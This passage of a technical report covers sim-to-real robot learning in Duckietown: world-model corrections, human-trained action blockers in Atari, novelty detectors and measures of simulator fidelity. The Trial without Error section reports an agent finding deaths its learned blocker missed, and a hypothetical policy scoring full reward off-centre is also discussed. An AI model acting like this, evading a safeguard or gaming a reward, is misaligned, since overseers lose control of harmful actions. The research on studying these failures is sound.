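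Li and Okhrin's simulated tests were harder than their tests on real robots. When the leader braked abruptly in simulation, the policy came within 0.48 seconds of a collision at the two robots' speeds, just below the 0.5-second threshold they had set for a critical situation. They consider this tolerable, and a conventional controller came closer, at 0.38 seconds. No comparable figure exists for the real robots.

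In the overtaking study, the real robot had an additional laser sensor and passed three parked robots and a slower one moving at constant speed. Li and Okhrin show its paths but do not count successes and failures. In simulation, 91% to 95% of overtaking manoeuvres succeeded, depending on the map. The real robot sometimes left the road after passing and then found its way back, which could be an accident on a public road.

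A later Duckiebot paper, *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025), takes a different approach to transfer. It describes a simulator that looks like a real track and a correction to the simulator's dynamics learned from recordings of real driving. An external motion tracker measures the robot's distance from the lane centre, which Li and Okhrin had to take from the robot's own error-prone estimates.

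## Correcting a Duckietown simulator with 17 minutes of real driving

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for many possible robots, so researchers don't need to know exactly how the real one behaves. Alternatively, they can record the real robot for a while and correct the simulator wherever its predictions were wrong. Vehicle dynamics are a good candidate for correction. In *Learning to drive fast on a DuckieTown highway*, Wiggers and Visser trained a small car in simulation and found that transfer to a real track worked surprisingly well but was very sensitive to the details of the car's dynamics.

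A simulator is easiest to correct when it describes the world with a few numbers. If it predicts that the robot will move 5 centimetres and the robot moves 4, the correction is −1. Camera images are much harder to correct. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, by a team at the University of California, Irvine, uses images 64 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per image. A few minutes of driving provides too little data to train a network to correct all of them, so the team's method, ReDRAW, corrects a compressed description of the scene.

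### A simulator made of neural networks

A world model is a learned simulator. It compresses each observation into a short code, then predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield used DreamerV3, which contains a world model, to predict future states in Atari games. The Irvine team built its own world model, DRAW, and added a correction to it to make ReDRAW.

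DRAW's code has 256 variables, each with four possible values (two bits), so it fits into 64 bytes. That is half the working memory of an Atari console and 1/192 the size of the raw image. Other parts of the model use the code to estimate the reward and whether the episode has ended. A policy can therefore practise entirely inside the model for up to 40 steps at a time, or four seconds of driving at the real robot's ten decisions a second.

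The method has three steps.

1. Train DRAW in a driving simulator. The team used 2 million simulated steps, the first 600,000 with random actions. For the rest, a separate exploring policy sought out situations in which the model's predictions were uncertain.
2. Freeze DRAW, so that later training can't change its codes, its predictions or its reward estimates.
3. Record 10,000 steps of real driving, about 17 minutes, and train a small network to correct DRAW's predictions.

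The driving policy is trained in the corrected model and then runs on the robot. Nobody has to measure how well the robot drove during the recording, because the frozen model estimates the reward from the code. This is useful because measuring reward on a real robot often takes extra sensors.

### The correction in one line

For each variable in the next code, DRAW produces four numbers called logits, one for each possible value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The correction network produces four more numbers, the residual, and ReDRAW adds them to the logits first:

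corrected probabilities = softmax(simulated logits + learned residual)

Suppose the simulated logits are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The first value has a probability of 71%, and the other three have just under 10% each. If the second value usually comes next in the real recording, the network might learn the residual −2, 2, 0 and 0. Adding this to the simulated logits gives 0, 2, 0 and 0, so the second value now has a probability of 71%. A residual of zero leaves the simulator's prediction unchanged.

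The frozen encoder turns each recorded observation into a code, and training adjusts the residual correction network so that its predictions match those codes. The network is small, with a single hidden layer of 256 units, and receives only the current code and action.

Its simplicity is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of one recording instead of how the robot generally behaves. Overfitting is a serious danger with so little data. Training on the robot data took 200,000 updates, each using 16 sequences of 64 steps, so the network processed each recorded step about 20,000 times on average.

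### First tests in altered simulators

The Irvine team first tried the method on four simulated control tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup. They changed the physics by adding a steady wind or a constant torque, or by reversing the controls, and recorded 40,000 steps of expert control in each altered version. They compared ReDRAW with ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps training the model's own weights on the new data.

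Fine-tuning sometimes helped at first, but every fine-tuned model eventually overfitted. ReDRAW kept its high performance through 3 million updates, or one to three days of training. This stability matters because someone has to decide when to stop training a physical robot's policy, and testing it on the robot every few thousand updates is rarely practical.

Adding a residual also worked better than training a new prediction network of the same size, even when that network received DRAW's prediction as an input. Giving the correction network more inputs worsened the results, which the team attributes to the extra complexity.

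When the team cut the recordings from 40,000 steps to 10,000, the length of the Duckiebot recording, ReDRAW sometimes overfitted too, particularly in the ball-catching task. Recordings of random actions were only occasionally enough, and the method worked much better when DRAW had explored the original simulator widely.

### A copy of the track made by Gaussian splatting

Wilson (2024) points out that building a copy of a real place from ready-made simulator objects is cumbersome. Gaussian splatting builds the copy from photographs instead. A program fits many soft-edged coloured blobs in three-dimensional space until they reproduce the photographs from each camera position. It can then draw the scene from new positions. The Irvine team made such a copy of its Duckietown track and ran it in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine.

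The splat reproduces the track's appearance but not the robot's motion, which the team programmed only roughly. The simulated robot also made six decisions a second, while the real one made ten. At 0.3 metres a second, the robot moves 5 centimetres between decisions in the simulator but only 3 in reality. This difference is fairly easy for a residual to learn because it is the same all around the track.

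Some visual differences remained, so the team varied the simulated camera's position, tilt and field of view, and altered the training images, for example by changing their colours. They trained DRAW to reconstruct the original image from the altered one, and its encoder learned to ignore lighting, hue and the placement of laboratory furniture. The encoder then processed the real camera's images without further training.

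The reward was stricter than in many lane-following experiments. The robot earned up to one point per step for progress along the lane centre, lost a point for each step spent more than 5 centimetres from it, and lost 100 points for leaving the track. In the final tests, the team used a motion tracker on the real robot to calculate the same reward.

### Results on the robot

The team trained each method four times with different random seeds and ran each resulting policy five times on the robot. Every run started at the same position and allowed 300 steps, or 30 seconds, for one lap. In a second test, the team reversed the robot's actions, so that a command to turn left turned it right. The recording used for that test also had reversed actions.

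| Method | Ordinary robot | Reversed actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReDRAW | Stayed close to the lane centre | Completed laps |
| DRAW, uncorrected | Completed laps, but far from the lane centre | No completed laps |
| DreamerV3, fine-tuned on the recording | Failed to adapt | No completed laps |
| DreamerV3, uncorrected | Left the track in every attempt | No completed laps |

With reversed actions, ReDRAW's average lap time was 24.2, presumably in seconds given the 30-second limit. This test is the clearest evidence that the correction works. An uncorrected policy that tries to steer back to the lane centre will steer further away, so ReDRAW could complete laps only because it had learned the reversal from the recording.

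The team did not test a policy that imitated the human driver. The recording contained competent driving on the same track, so such a policy might also have completed laps, at least with the random actions removed from the data. The results therefore show that 17 minutes of real data were enough for ReDRAW, but not how much real data the simulator saved in training. The team also did not check whether rewards in the corrected model matched those on the robot, so it is unknown how well the model predicts the robot's performance.

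The robot tests are too short to establish a low failure rate. Each method drove for at most ten minutes per test. The paper reports average reward, lap time and distance from the lane centre, but not how many of ReDRAW's 20 runs ended off the track. Even if none did, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, and the runs came from only four trained policies.

### Similar in simulation, different on the robot

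DRAW and DreamerV3 performed similarly in the driving simulator after the same amount of exploration and with the same altered images. Without correction, DRAW finished laps on the ordinary robot, while DreamerV3 left the track every time. Their simulated rewards did not predict this difference.

The Irvine team speculates that DreamerV3's memory caused the difference, but no experiment on the robot changed the memory alone. DreamerV3's policy uses a running summary of earlier observations and actions. The real robot responds to commands differently from the simulated one, so it produces sequences that were not in DreamerV3's training data, and the summary may become inaccurate. DRAW's policy uses only the current image and velocities, so an error in one step's code does not carry over into the next.

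Memory does not always prevent transfer. In *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021) trained policies in a simulator with an earlier version of Dreamer and transferred them to a model racing car. These policies used laser distance measurements instead of camera images. Li and Okhrin's most reliable Duckiebot policy also had memory. One possible reason for the different results is that a policy can use memory to infer how a robot handles only if handling varied during training. The Irvine team varied the simulated camera but relied on the residual to deal with differences in dynamics.

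### Which differences a small correction can learn

*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* acknowledges that ReDRAW's resistance to overfitting may have a drawback, because a simple correction trained on little data may capture only conceptually simple changes. A single rule describes reversed controls everywhere on the track, so they are easier to learn than a slippery patch on one bend, even though the patch is a smaller change. At 24 seconds a lap, 17 minutes of driving is about 41 laps. If the robot crosses the patch in half a second, only about 200 of the 10,000 recorded steps show its effect.

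In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues also trained world models in simulation, then adapted them to real robots with 15 to 30 minutes of real data. They report substantial gains for robots that handle objects and for four-legged robots, including on foam and a slippery slope. These surfaces are more realistic than reversed controls, although a robot walking on foam meets the same difference from simulation at almost every step.

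Some differences would remain hard to correct even with more data. ReDRAW assumes that the current image and velocities contain everything needed to predict what happens next. A camera image doesn't show the battery's charge, so the correction can learn only its average effect over the recording. Delay also breaks the assumption, because the robot's movement then depends on earlier commands. The correction network doesn't receive those commands, and the measured velocities reflect only part of their effect. The team leaves such cases to future work.

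The method also depends on the encoder working correctly on real images. If the encoder consistently placed the robot 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the residual would learn to predict these wrong codes, and the frozen reward estimate would be based on them. The policy could then learn to drive 3 centimetres off centre and still receive full reward in the model. The motion tracker in the Irvine tests would have revealed such an error, but most robots have no external tracker in normal use. As with image translation, the encoder might also remove an unfamiliar obstacle. If a clear road and a blocked one produce the same code, no correction to the predictions can distinguish them.

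### Little evidence about dangerous states

The recording combined proficient human driving with random actions chosen to be safe. Like other demonstrations of good driving, it therefore contains little data on leaving the road and probably none on collisions. If the robot spent 1% of the recording near the edge of the road, the correction network had only about ten seconds of data on the situations from which the policy has to learn to recover.

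Full-size driving has a similar problem. *ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, reports that driving world models developed only from expert driving on real roads have difficulty representing hazardous or non-expert behaviour. ReDRAW has an advantage because DRAW explored the simulator widely, with random actions and a penalty for leaving the track, before the team froze the model. ReDRAW can therefore predict what happens in dangerous states, but those predictions combine the simulator's rough physics with a correction learned almost entirely from safe driving.

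The correction could even make those predictions worse. Suppose the real robot turns more sharply than the simulated one at ordinary speeds, but slides wide when it enters a bend too fast. A residual learned from careful driving would increase the predicted turn in both cases, so the policy might learn to take the bend at a speed that sends the real robot off the road. Someone could check this by driving a Duckiebot too fast into a few bends and comparing its path with the model's prediction.

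## Two learned safeguards: an action blocker in Atari and a novelty detector on a Duckiebot

Researchers can leave the simulator and the policy unchanged and run a second learned component that can override the policy. The look-ahead shield for Atari agents could also override the policy, but it needed an exact copy of the game. A classifier trained on examples needs only the current observation, so it could in principle run on a real robot. The examples can be actions that a person judged catastrophic or images of ordinary, clear roads.

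### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to train Atari agents without a single catastrophic action, which they define as one the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a learning car may drive slowly but may never hit a pedestrian. Their method has three stages.

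1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers train a neural network, the blocker, on the person's decisions. It takes in the screen image and the proposed action, and estimates whether the person would have blocked it.
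3. The blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker stops any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues chose this threshold so that the blocker would stop every catastrophic action, even though this meant blocking some harmless ones too.

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers labeled one outcome in each game a catastrophe. They chose outcomes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

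| Game | Declared catastrophe | What happens to a blocked action | Catastrophes with the blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up instead | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent makes the same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent has to choose again | About 1 in 10,000 frames |

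Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died once every 200 frames, and the blocker reduced that rate by a factor of 50. Blocking did not noticeably slow learning in any of the games.

The Pong blocker also worked with agents other than the one it had trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by an agent that used a different learning algorithm and by an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This matters because a safeguard that works for only one policy would need new human labels whenever that policy changed.

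### Why a large penalty was not enough

A simpler method is to penalise catastrophes heavily without blocking any actions. Saunders and colleagues tested this on agents that a person had overseen at first. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 points, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

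The researchers traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a network lose something it learned earlier. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new data contain almost no examples of the penalty. Further updates can then gradually erase what it learned, until it enters the zone again and relearns to avoid it. In one trained agent, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

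To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe while the blocker was protecting it. An agent that kept learning made 0.012 attempts per game, while one with frozen weights made 0.003. A frozen agent that always chose its top-ranked action instead of sampling made none. A policy that keeps learning after deployment may therefore need its blocker permanently.

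### How training can find gaps in a blocker

The first blocker for Road Runner worked well early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The agent had found a kind of death that the blocker did not recognise because it looked different from the examples in the blocker's training data.

This failure was not purely chance, because a well-timed death in Road Runner can increase the score. Training rewarded any harmful behaviour that got past the blocker, and the agent's random exploration acted as a search for such behaviour. A test on recorded decisions can't reveal this problem, because the recordings come from an agent that had not yet found a way past the blocker.

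The researchers then checked the 20,000 labelled frames and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. The retrained blocker reduced the average death rate by another factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not prevent every death. This reduction suggests that a few wrong labels can matter a great deal.

### The cost of watching for rare events

The main practical limit is the human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

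C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total watching time, t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

Those hours were enough only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take

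0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds

Teaching the blocker one very simple rule takes about 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which agents can fall off ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year. An agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges.

Choosing starting positions carefully can save some labelling time. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay left of the first barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that labelling would otherwise have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a simulator, but on a road it would mean deliberately putting a car in danger.

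By the same formula, if a supervised car needed a safety intervention once every 1,000 kilometres, collecting the 120 examples that sufficed for Pong would take 120,000 kilometres of driving. Real hazards are also far more varied than a forbidden strip of screen, and a human supervisor can't slow down traffic to have time to decide.

Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would easily provide many examples. But a blocker trained on those examples would itself be subject to the reality gap.

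More recent methods try to reduce the human role further. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent for robot training that learns when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control to the policy. A person still watches in case the agent fails.

### A safety layer for a learning Duckiebot

Jan Steinmüller's thesis, *Safe-RL-Duckietown*, put a safety layer on a Duckiebot while it learned to follow a lane with deep Q-learning. Duckietown (2024) reports that the layer greatly improved safety. The robot learned faster because it took fewer actions with low or negative rewards, and the layer added almost no execution time.

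A person still had to watch the Duckiebot and intervene, though less often than without the layer. These interventions also disturbed the learning, because the Duckiebot could not detect them and so could receive the wrong reward for its last action. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the software recorded every block and penalised the agent for it.

The summary gives no counts of unsafe actions or interventions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The safety layer also did not handle other vehicles in the lane. The thesis supports using a safety layer to make training on a cheap robot easier, but not to replace the person.

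### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

A blocker has to learn from examples of danger, which are scarce. An out-of-distribution detector doesn't need such examples because it trains only on ordinary data and raises an alarm when an observation looks unlike that data. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested such a detector on a Duckiebot, where an alarm set the wheel speeds to zero.

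The detector is part of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The code has 30 variables, and for each one the network outputs a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a single number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but also pulls every curve towards a reference curve, usually one with mean 0 and variance 1. The curves for images like those in the training data should therefore be fairly close to the reference, and closer than the curves for unusual images.

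The score adds up these distances, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the usual reference curve, this is

score = Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum covers the variables that respond most strongly to the kind of change the detector is meant to find. A variable that matches the reference adds 0. If its variance stays the same but its mean moves to 2, it adds 2, and if its mean moves to 3, it adds 4.5. A single variable far from the reference can therefore trigger an alarm by itself.

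Yuhas and colleagues trained the network on 2,350 images of real roads, then on half of the 1,240 images from their own track. They set the alarm threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for ordinary images, so about one ordinary image in five scores above it. If images from a clear road scored the same way and independently of one another, a robot that checked an image every 0.54 seconds would stop needlessly about every 2.7 seconds.

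### Forty drives towards an obstacle

Yuhas and colleagues ran ten trials with each of four obstacles. In each trial, the Duckiebot started 70 centimetres from an obstacle in its lane and drove towards it. The robot was supposed to stop within 60 centimetres of the obstacle, without hitting it.

| Result | Runs out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Stopped more than 60 cm away | 2 |
| Stopped between 20 and 60 cm away | 13 |
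| Stopped within 20 cm | 20 |
| Hit the obstacle | 5 |

The robot collided in 5 of 40 runs (12.5%), and its median stopping distance was 14.5 centimetres. Because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is wide, from about 4% to 27%.

In every run, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the detector's threshold, but in the five collisions the result came too late. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi without a graphics processor and took a median of about 0.54 seconds per image, so it could check only about one in 16 of the camera's images. Before each collision, its last two checks each took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds, longer than the median.

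An obstacle can come into view just after the detector has started checking an older image. The detector must finish that image before it can check one that shows the obstacle, so the delay can span two checks. In the slowest case, the last two checks took 2.53 seconds in total. A robot moving at 0.3 metres a second would travel 76 centimetres in that time, which is more than the 60-centimetre zone.

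The experiment was narrower than the paper's title suggests. A hand-written program steered the robot, so the detector was not protecting a learned policy. The researchers also defined an unfamiliar image as one with an obstacle in the lane, and every run included an obstacle. The test therefore measured how well the detector responded to obstacles, but not how often it would stop the robot on an empty road.

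### What a delay costs

A Duckiebot moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 6 centimetres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is slightly longer than the joystick robot's 165 milliseconds. A car moving at 14 metres a second, or about 50 kilometres an hour, travels 2.8 metres in the same time. The table also includes the distances for the Duckiebot detectors' measured times.

| Delay | Example | Distance at 0.3 m/s | Distance at 14 m/s |
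| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 s | Illustration | 6 cm | 2.8 m |
| 0.54 s | Median check by the 2021 detector | 16 cm | 7.6 m |
| 0.8 s | Upper limit for a later detector | 24 cm | 11.2 m |
| 1.33 s | Slowest check before a collision | 40 cm | 18.6 m |

These distances are in addition to the roughly 14 metres that a car at this speed needs to brake. The last column shows that a delay that is harmless on a model robot can be dangerous on a road. It does not predict how a car would perform, because a car would normally carry a faster computer.

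In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) tested the later detector in the table by using confetti to imitate snow in front of a Duckiebot. This version looked for unusual motion between successive images and ran on a more powerful computer. Running alone, it took an average of 53 milliseconds, a tenth of the earlier version's median. But when the robot also ran lane following and object detection, responses took up to 800 milliseconds. The object detector slowed down even more, probably because the robot's processor and memory were nearly full. Yuhas and Easwaran report that the robot stopped in time, but they don't give the number of trials.

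A detector can therefore make the policy it protects less safe by slowing it down. *Testing Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix* (Gagné-Labelle, Sasseville and Bosteels, 2025) studied how delay affects driving policies in Duckietown's newer simulator. Duckietown's *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning failed with delays of 0.1 seconds or more. A version that also took the previous action into account coped with longer delays but failed at one second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that a monitor check the policy's latency and outputs as well as its inputs, which would help detect such delays.

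### Missed hazards against needless stops

Lowering the threshold makes the detector raise the alarm earlier. Yuhas and colleagues used their logs to calculate where the robot would have stopped at other thresholds. At lower ones, it would have stopped further from the obstacle and collided less often, but it would also have stopped more often while the obstacle was still too far away to matter, and at a threshold of zero it would never have moved.

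In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) weigh the two kinds of error by severity. They give a missed hazard a severity of 3, since it can cause a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1, since another car may hit the vehicle from behind. The risk is then

risk = 3 × P(missed hazard) + 1 × P(needless braking)

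Researchers tested a braking system on simulated street images with added rain, using a small computer that had to process each image within 250 milliseconds. Adding a novelty detector and readjusting both components reduced the risk from 0.634 to 0.210, a relative reduction of 67%. The 42.3% reduction reported in the paper is the absolute difference between the two values.

Needless braking accounted for most of the remaining risk, so it must have happened on more than a tenth of the test images. Many of these images showed heavy rain, so ordinary driving would probably produce fewer false alarms. With a 200-millisecond deadline, no combination of the two components met the researchers' limits.

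The best threshold also depends on how common hazards are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a hazard, and a designer can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | Needless stops | Total cost if a miss counts 3 | Total cost if a miss counts 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 200 | 203 | 300 |
| High | 5 | 10 | 25 | 510 |

With a weight of 3, the high threshold is best even though it misses half the hazards, because hazards are so rare, but with a weight of 100, the medium threshold is best. A threshold chosen on a test set full of hazards could therefore work poorly on an ordinary road. Setting the weights also requires a judgement about harm that the detector's accuracy can't settle.

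### Unfamiliar images and dangerous ones

Even a perfect novelty detector would raise false alarms and miss hazards, because it detects novelty rather than danger. A lane marking in a new shade of yellow is unfamiliar but harmless, and braking for it could cause an accident. A pedestrian stepping into the road may look much like thousands of training images, so the detector would correctly raise no alarm, and the car would hit the pedestrian if the policy failed to react.

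Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliar movements can be harmless. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the network kept the pole upright.

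They therefore propose predicting violations of a safety property directly. For the cart, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. At each step, the smaller of the two remaining margins is

margin = min(12 − |pole angle|, 2.4 − |cart position|)

The monitor predicts the system's movements and raises an alarm if the margin could fall to zero or below at any of the coming steps. It adds an allowance for prediction errors, which grows after each error larger than the allowance and shrinks otherwise. This keeps the long-run share of such errors close to a chosen level, such as 5%, even in unfamiliar conditions. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so these errors could still come just before a crash.

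Lin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks: predicting collisions between an F1Tenth model car and fixed obstacles, and between a race car and moving ones. It predicted a high share of the collisions in time, including in unfamiliar conditions. However, they assume the monitor is given the map, the vehicle's state and every obstacle's position without error. A Duckiebot has to estimate these mainly from its camera, and the estimates are least reliable when the image is unlike anything in the training data.

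## Whether a simulator ranks driving policies as reality does

Several of the Duckiebot experiments compared policies that drove about equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot. DRAW and DreamerV3, for example, had similar scores in simulation, but DreamerV3 left the track every time on the robot. A team that uses a simulator to choose a policy or tune a safeguard needs to know how far it can trust such simulated comparisons. *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains* (Courchesne, Censi and Paull, 2021) proposes ways to measure this and tests them in Duckietown.

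### Predicting and teaching

Courchesne and colleagues measure a simulator's predictive value (how well simulated results forecast real ones) separately from its teaching value (how much real training data it saves). They reject the more obvious method, which is to send the same commands to the simulated and the real robot and compare the camera images, because it ignores the task. A wrong wall colour changes thousands of pixels but may not affect lane following, and a short delay can send the robot off the road while hardly changing any single image. The comparison also doesn't show how useful the simulator is for training.

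The simplest measure of prediction is the difference in task results, which they call the proxy predictivity value (PPV). For one policy π, it is

PPV(π) = Σ_k β_k | M_k,sim(π) − M_k,real(π) |

where M_k is the result on metric k, such as distance driven or survival time, and β_k is a weight that puts metres and seconds on a common scale. Despite the name, a lower value is better and zero is perfect.

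Someone has to choose the weights, which makes the result partly subjective. The proxy relative predictivity value (PRPV) avoids this by using only the ranking of the policies:

PRPV = Σ_i Σ_j | a_sim(i, j) − a_real(i, j) |

Here a(i, j) is 1 if policy i beats policy j on every metric, 0 if j beats i on every metric, and ½ if each is better on at least one.

If three policies rank A, B, C in simulation and A, C, B on the robot, only one pair has changed places. The sum counts that pair twice, as B against C and C against B, so the PRPV is 2. If B beats C on both metrics in simulation but on only one in reality, the pair adds ½ twice, for a total of 1. The maximum is 6 for three policies and 90 for ten, so PRPVs are comparable only between simulators tested with the same policies.

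Teaching value has its own measure, the proxy learning value (PLV):

PLV = real samples needed without the simulator − real samples needed after training in it

Both counts refer to reaching the same performance on the real robot. The PLV depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, because some algorithms make better use of simulated data than others.

### A perfect ranking with ten times the risk

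A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still be badly wrong about risk. Suppose three policies have these failure rates per lap:

| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 3% | 30% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the PRPV is 0. A team that uses the simulator to choose a policy will correctly choose A. If the team also believes the simulated failure rate, it will expect one failure in 100 laps but get one in 10.

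Two other common measures also miss this error. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) uses the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results, which it calls the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). The SRCC is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope, so it is 1 here. The mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, uses only the pairs of policies that simulation puts in the wrong order. It takes each policy's largest real performance difference among those pairs and averages these values over all policies. No pair is in the wrong order here, so the measure is 0.

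The mean bias error does detect the problem. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated tests for surgical robots, defines it as the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. In the example, the differences are 9, 18 and 27 percentage points, so the mean bias error is 18 points. The PPV would also detect the problem.

If the real failure rate were always ten times the simulated one, testers could estimate it by multiplying the simulated rate by ten. But they would need real failures to find that factor, and it might not hold for the next policy, especially one that had learned to exploit the simulator.

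### Tuning Gym-Duckietown by its rankings

Courchesne and colleagues took ten lane-following entries from a later round of the AI Driving Olympics and ran them in Gym-Duckietown and on a real robot. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and was scored on distance along the lane and survival time. They then changed one simulator setting at a time and checked which value gave the lowest PRPV.

They began with wheel trim, a setting whose correct value they knew. Trim makes a robot pull to one side, and they had calibrated the real robot to drive straight, so the simulated trim should be zero. The PRPV was lowest at zero and rose as the trim moved away from it. They tried three values for each of the other settings.

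| Setting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Command delay | The existing value of 50 milliseconds seemed good |
| Camera angle | The existing value seemed good |
| Camera blur | Less blur would give better predictions |

Duckietown's engineers had added blur to make the simulator more realistic, but the amount they chose apparently made its rankings worse. Courchesne and colleagues say the method could also tune field of view, though they report no test of it.

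If two policies are equally good, chance decides which comes out ahead in each set of runs. The simulated and real orders will then disagree half the time, so that pair would add an average of 1 point to even a perfect simulator's PRPV. Courchesne and colleagues averaged several runs per policy and acknowledge that the measure should account for randomness, but their definition does not.

### A poor predictor can be a good teacher

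To measure how useful simulators are for training, Courchesne and colleagues trained a lane-following network by imitation. With real data alone, it needed 9,000 labelled samples to reach a score of about 55. The score is the number of seconds driven, up to 60, minus one for each second with one wheel outside the lane and two for each second with both outside. They then tried training the network in simulation first, using simulators with three different camera angles.

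| Simulated camera angle | Score on the robot with no real data | Real samples needed | Real samples saved (PLV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3° | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 19° | 47.4 | 250 | 8,750 |
| 35° | 5.4 | 750 | 8,250 |

With the simulator's camera at 3 or 35 degrees, the network failed almost at once on the real robot. These simulators still reduced the real data needed by 89% and 92%, nearly as much as the 97% reduction at 19 degrees, so a zero-shot test would have made them look almost useless when they were not.

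Domain randomisation relies on the same difference between teaching and predicting. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) point out that deliberately wrong simulators have worked very well for training, whereas methods for evaluating robots usually assume that a simulator should be as close to reality as possible. They propose a way to evaluate robots by combining real tests with simulators that are wrong but informative.

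A high PLV doesn't mean that training is safe, because the basic formula counts every real sample equally, whether a person recorded it while driving carefully or the half-trained policy generated it while driving. Courchesne and colleagues give another version that weights the two kinds of data separately, since the policy's own trials are usually riskier. Both versions require someone to train a policy entirely on the real machine for comparison. That is practical with a Duckiebot, but with a car it would mean doing the dangerous training that the simulator is supposed to replace.

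### Five finalists in the 2018 contest

The first AI Driving Olympics, in 2018, provides an early comparison between Gym-Duckietown and the physical town. Zilly and colleagues report the finalists' ranking in simulation and the results of each finalist's five runs on a real robot.

| Finalist | Place in simulation | Tiles driven on the real track | Seconds before leaving the lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
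| Wei Gao | 1 | 18 | 37 |
| SAIC Moscow | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| JetBrains | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Jon Plante | 4 | 9 | 34 |
| Vincent Mai | 5 | 6 or 9 | 23 |

Mai's five runs add up to 6 tiles, but the published total is 9. When policies are ranked by distance, with ties broken by time, three or four of the ten pairs of policies change order between simulation and reality, depending on which total is right. This gives a PRPV of 6 or 8. A random order would average 10, so the simulator's ranking was only slightly better than chance.

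Gao won both in simulation and in reality, but 12 of his 18 real tiles came from a single run. By median distance, the measure in the contest's written rules, Plante would have won with 2 tiles against 1 for each of the others. Five runs are too few to establish the real order, so they are also too few to test whether the simulator reproduces it.

The comparison is also harder because about 110 people entered and only the five best in simulation reached the final. The simulator might have been good at separating competent entries from hopeless ones but poor at ordering the top five.

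Some evidence suggests that screening in simulation also rejected good policies. Zilly and colleagues report that Duckietown's established lane follower, which had worked on real robots since 2016, did badly in the simulator. Mai found that settings tuned for the best simulated performance worked poorly on his robot. A competition that admits only the best simulated entries can therefore eliminate the policies that would drive best in reality.

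### From CARLA to Gym-Duckietown to a Duckiebot

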